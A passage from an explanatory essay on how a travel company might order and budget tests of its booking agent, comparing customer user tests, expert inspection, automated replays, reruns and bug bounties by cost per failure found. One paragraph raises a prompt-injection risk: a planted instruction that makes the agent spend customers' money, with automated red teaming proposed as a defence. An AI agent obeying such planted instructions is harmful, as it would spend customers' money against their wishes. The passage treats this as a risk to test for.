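Next, 30 customers each spend an hour with the agent while a specialist observes. Their tasks should focus on failures whose harm depends on what people do next. One task could be moving a flight home back a day, to see whether customers notice that the airline will reprice the whole ticket. Another could be canceling one hotel night, to see whether they check what "Done" means. Customers aren't needed to establish that revealing a passport number is harmful. The customers' pay is $450 of the $4,250,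 so cutting it would save little.

The inspection and the tests together cost about $500 per confirmed failure mode, compared with $850 for the user test. The user test may still be worth keeping. If the five failures it found were misunderstandings that no inspector had predicted, paying customers would otherwise have had to find them. Cost per failure also doesn't measure severity, so the company should compare the cost per serious failure separately wherever it has found enough of them.

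The last $4,710 pays for rerunning the 2,000 test requests after the repairs. Without the rerun, the company would know what was wrong with the old version but not whether the new one was better.

### What would change the order

A company with thousands of old customer conversations and a reliable program for grading bookings should start with random tests. In their 2015 paper, Böhme and Paul similarly recommend starting with random testing and switching to the systematic method once it is likely to find more per unit of time. The travel company could replay old requests until new failure modes became rare, then ask its inspectors to look for what the replays had missed. That way, the inspectors wouldn't spend their two days on faults that a $2 run can reveal.

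If most of the harm depends on people's decisions, as it did with the medical assistants, a small user test should come first. If that test shows that people can't get the right answers out of an assistant, the company can redesign how the assistant asks questions before paying for thousands of tests of answers that users might never reach.

Security can also change the order. If a planted instruction could make the agent spend customers' money, the company should test for that before putting real cards at risk, and an automated red team that can try thousands of attacks may be the best first purchase. A bounty is less suitable as a small company's only test. It limits what the company pays if nobody succeeds, but a lack of reports could mean either that the agent is secure or that few skilled people tried.

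Tests become better value when the company updates its agent often, because it pays the $1,600 for writing requests and graders only once but pays inspectors for every inspection. The company could rerun its tests after each monthly update and bring the inspectors back only when the agent gains an ability the tests don't cover, such as booking rental cars.
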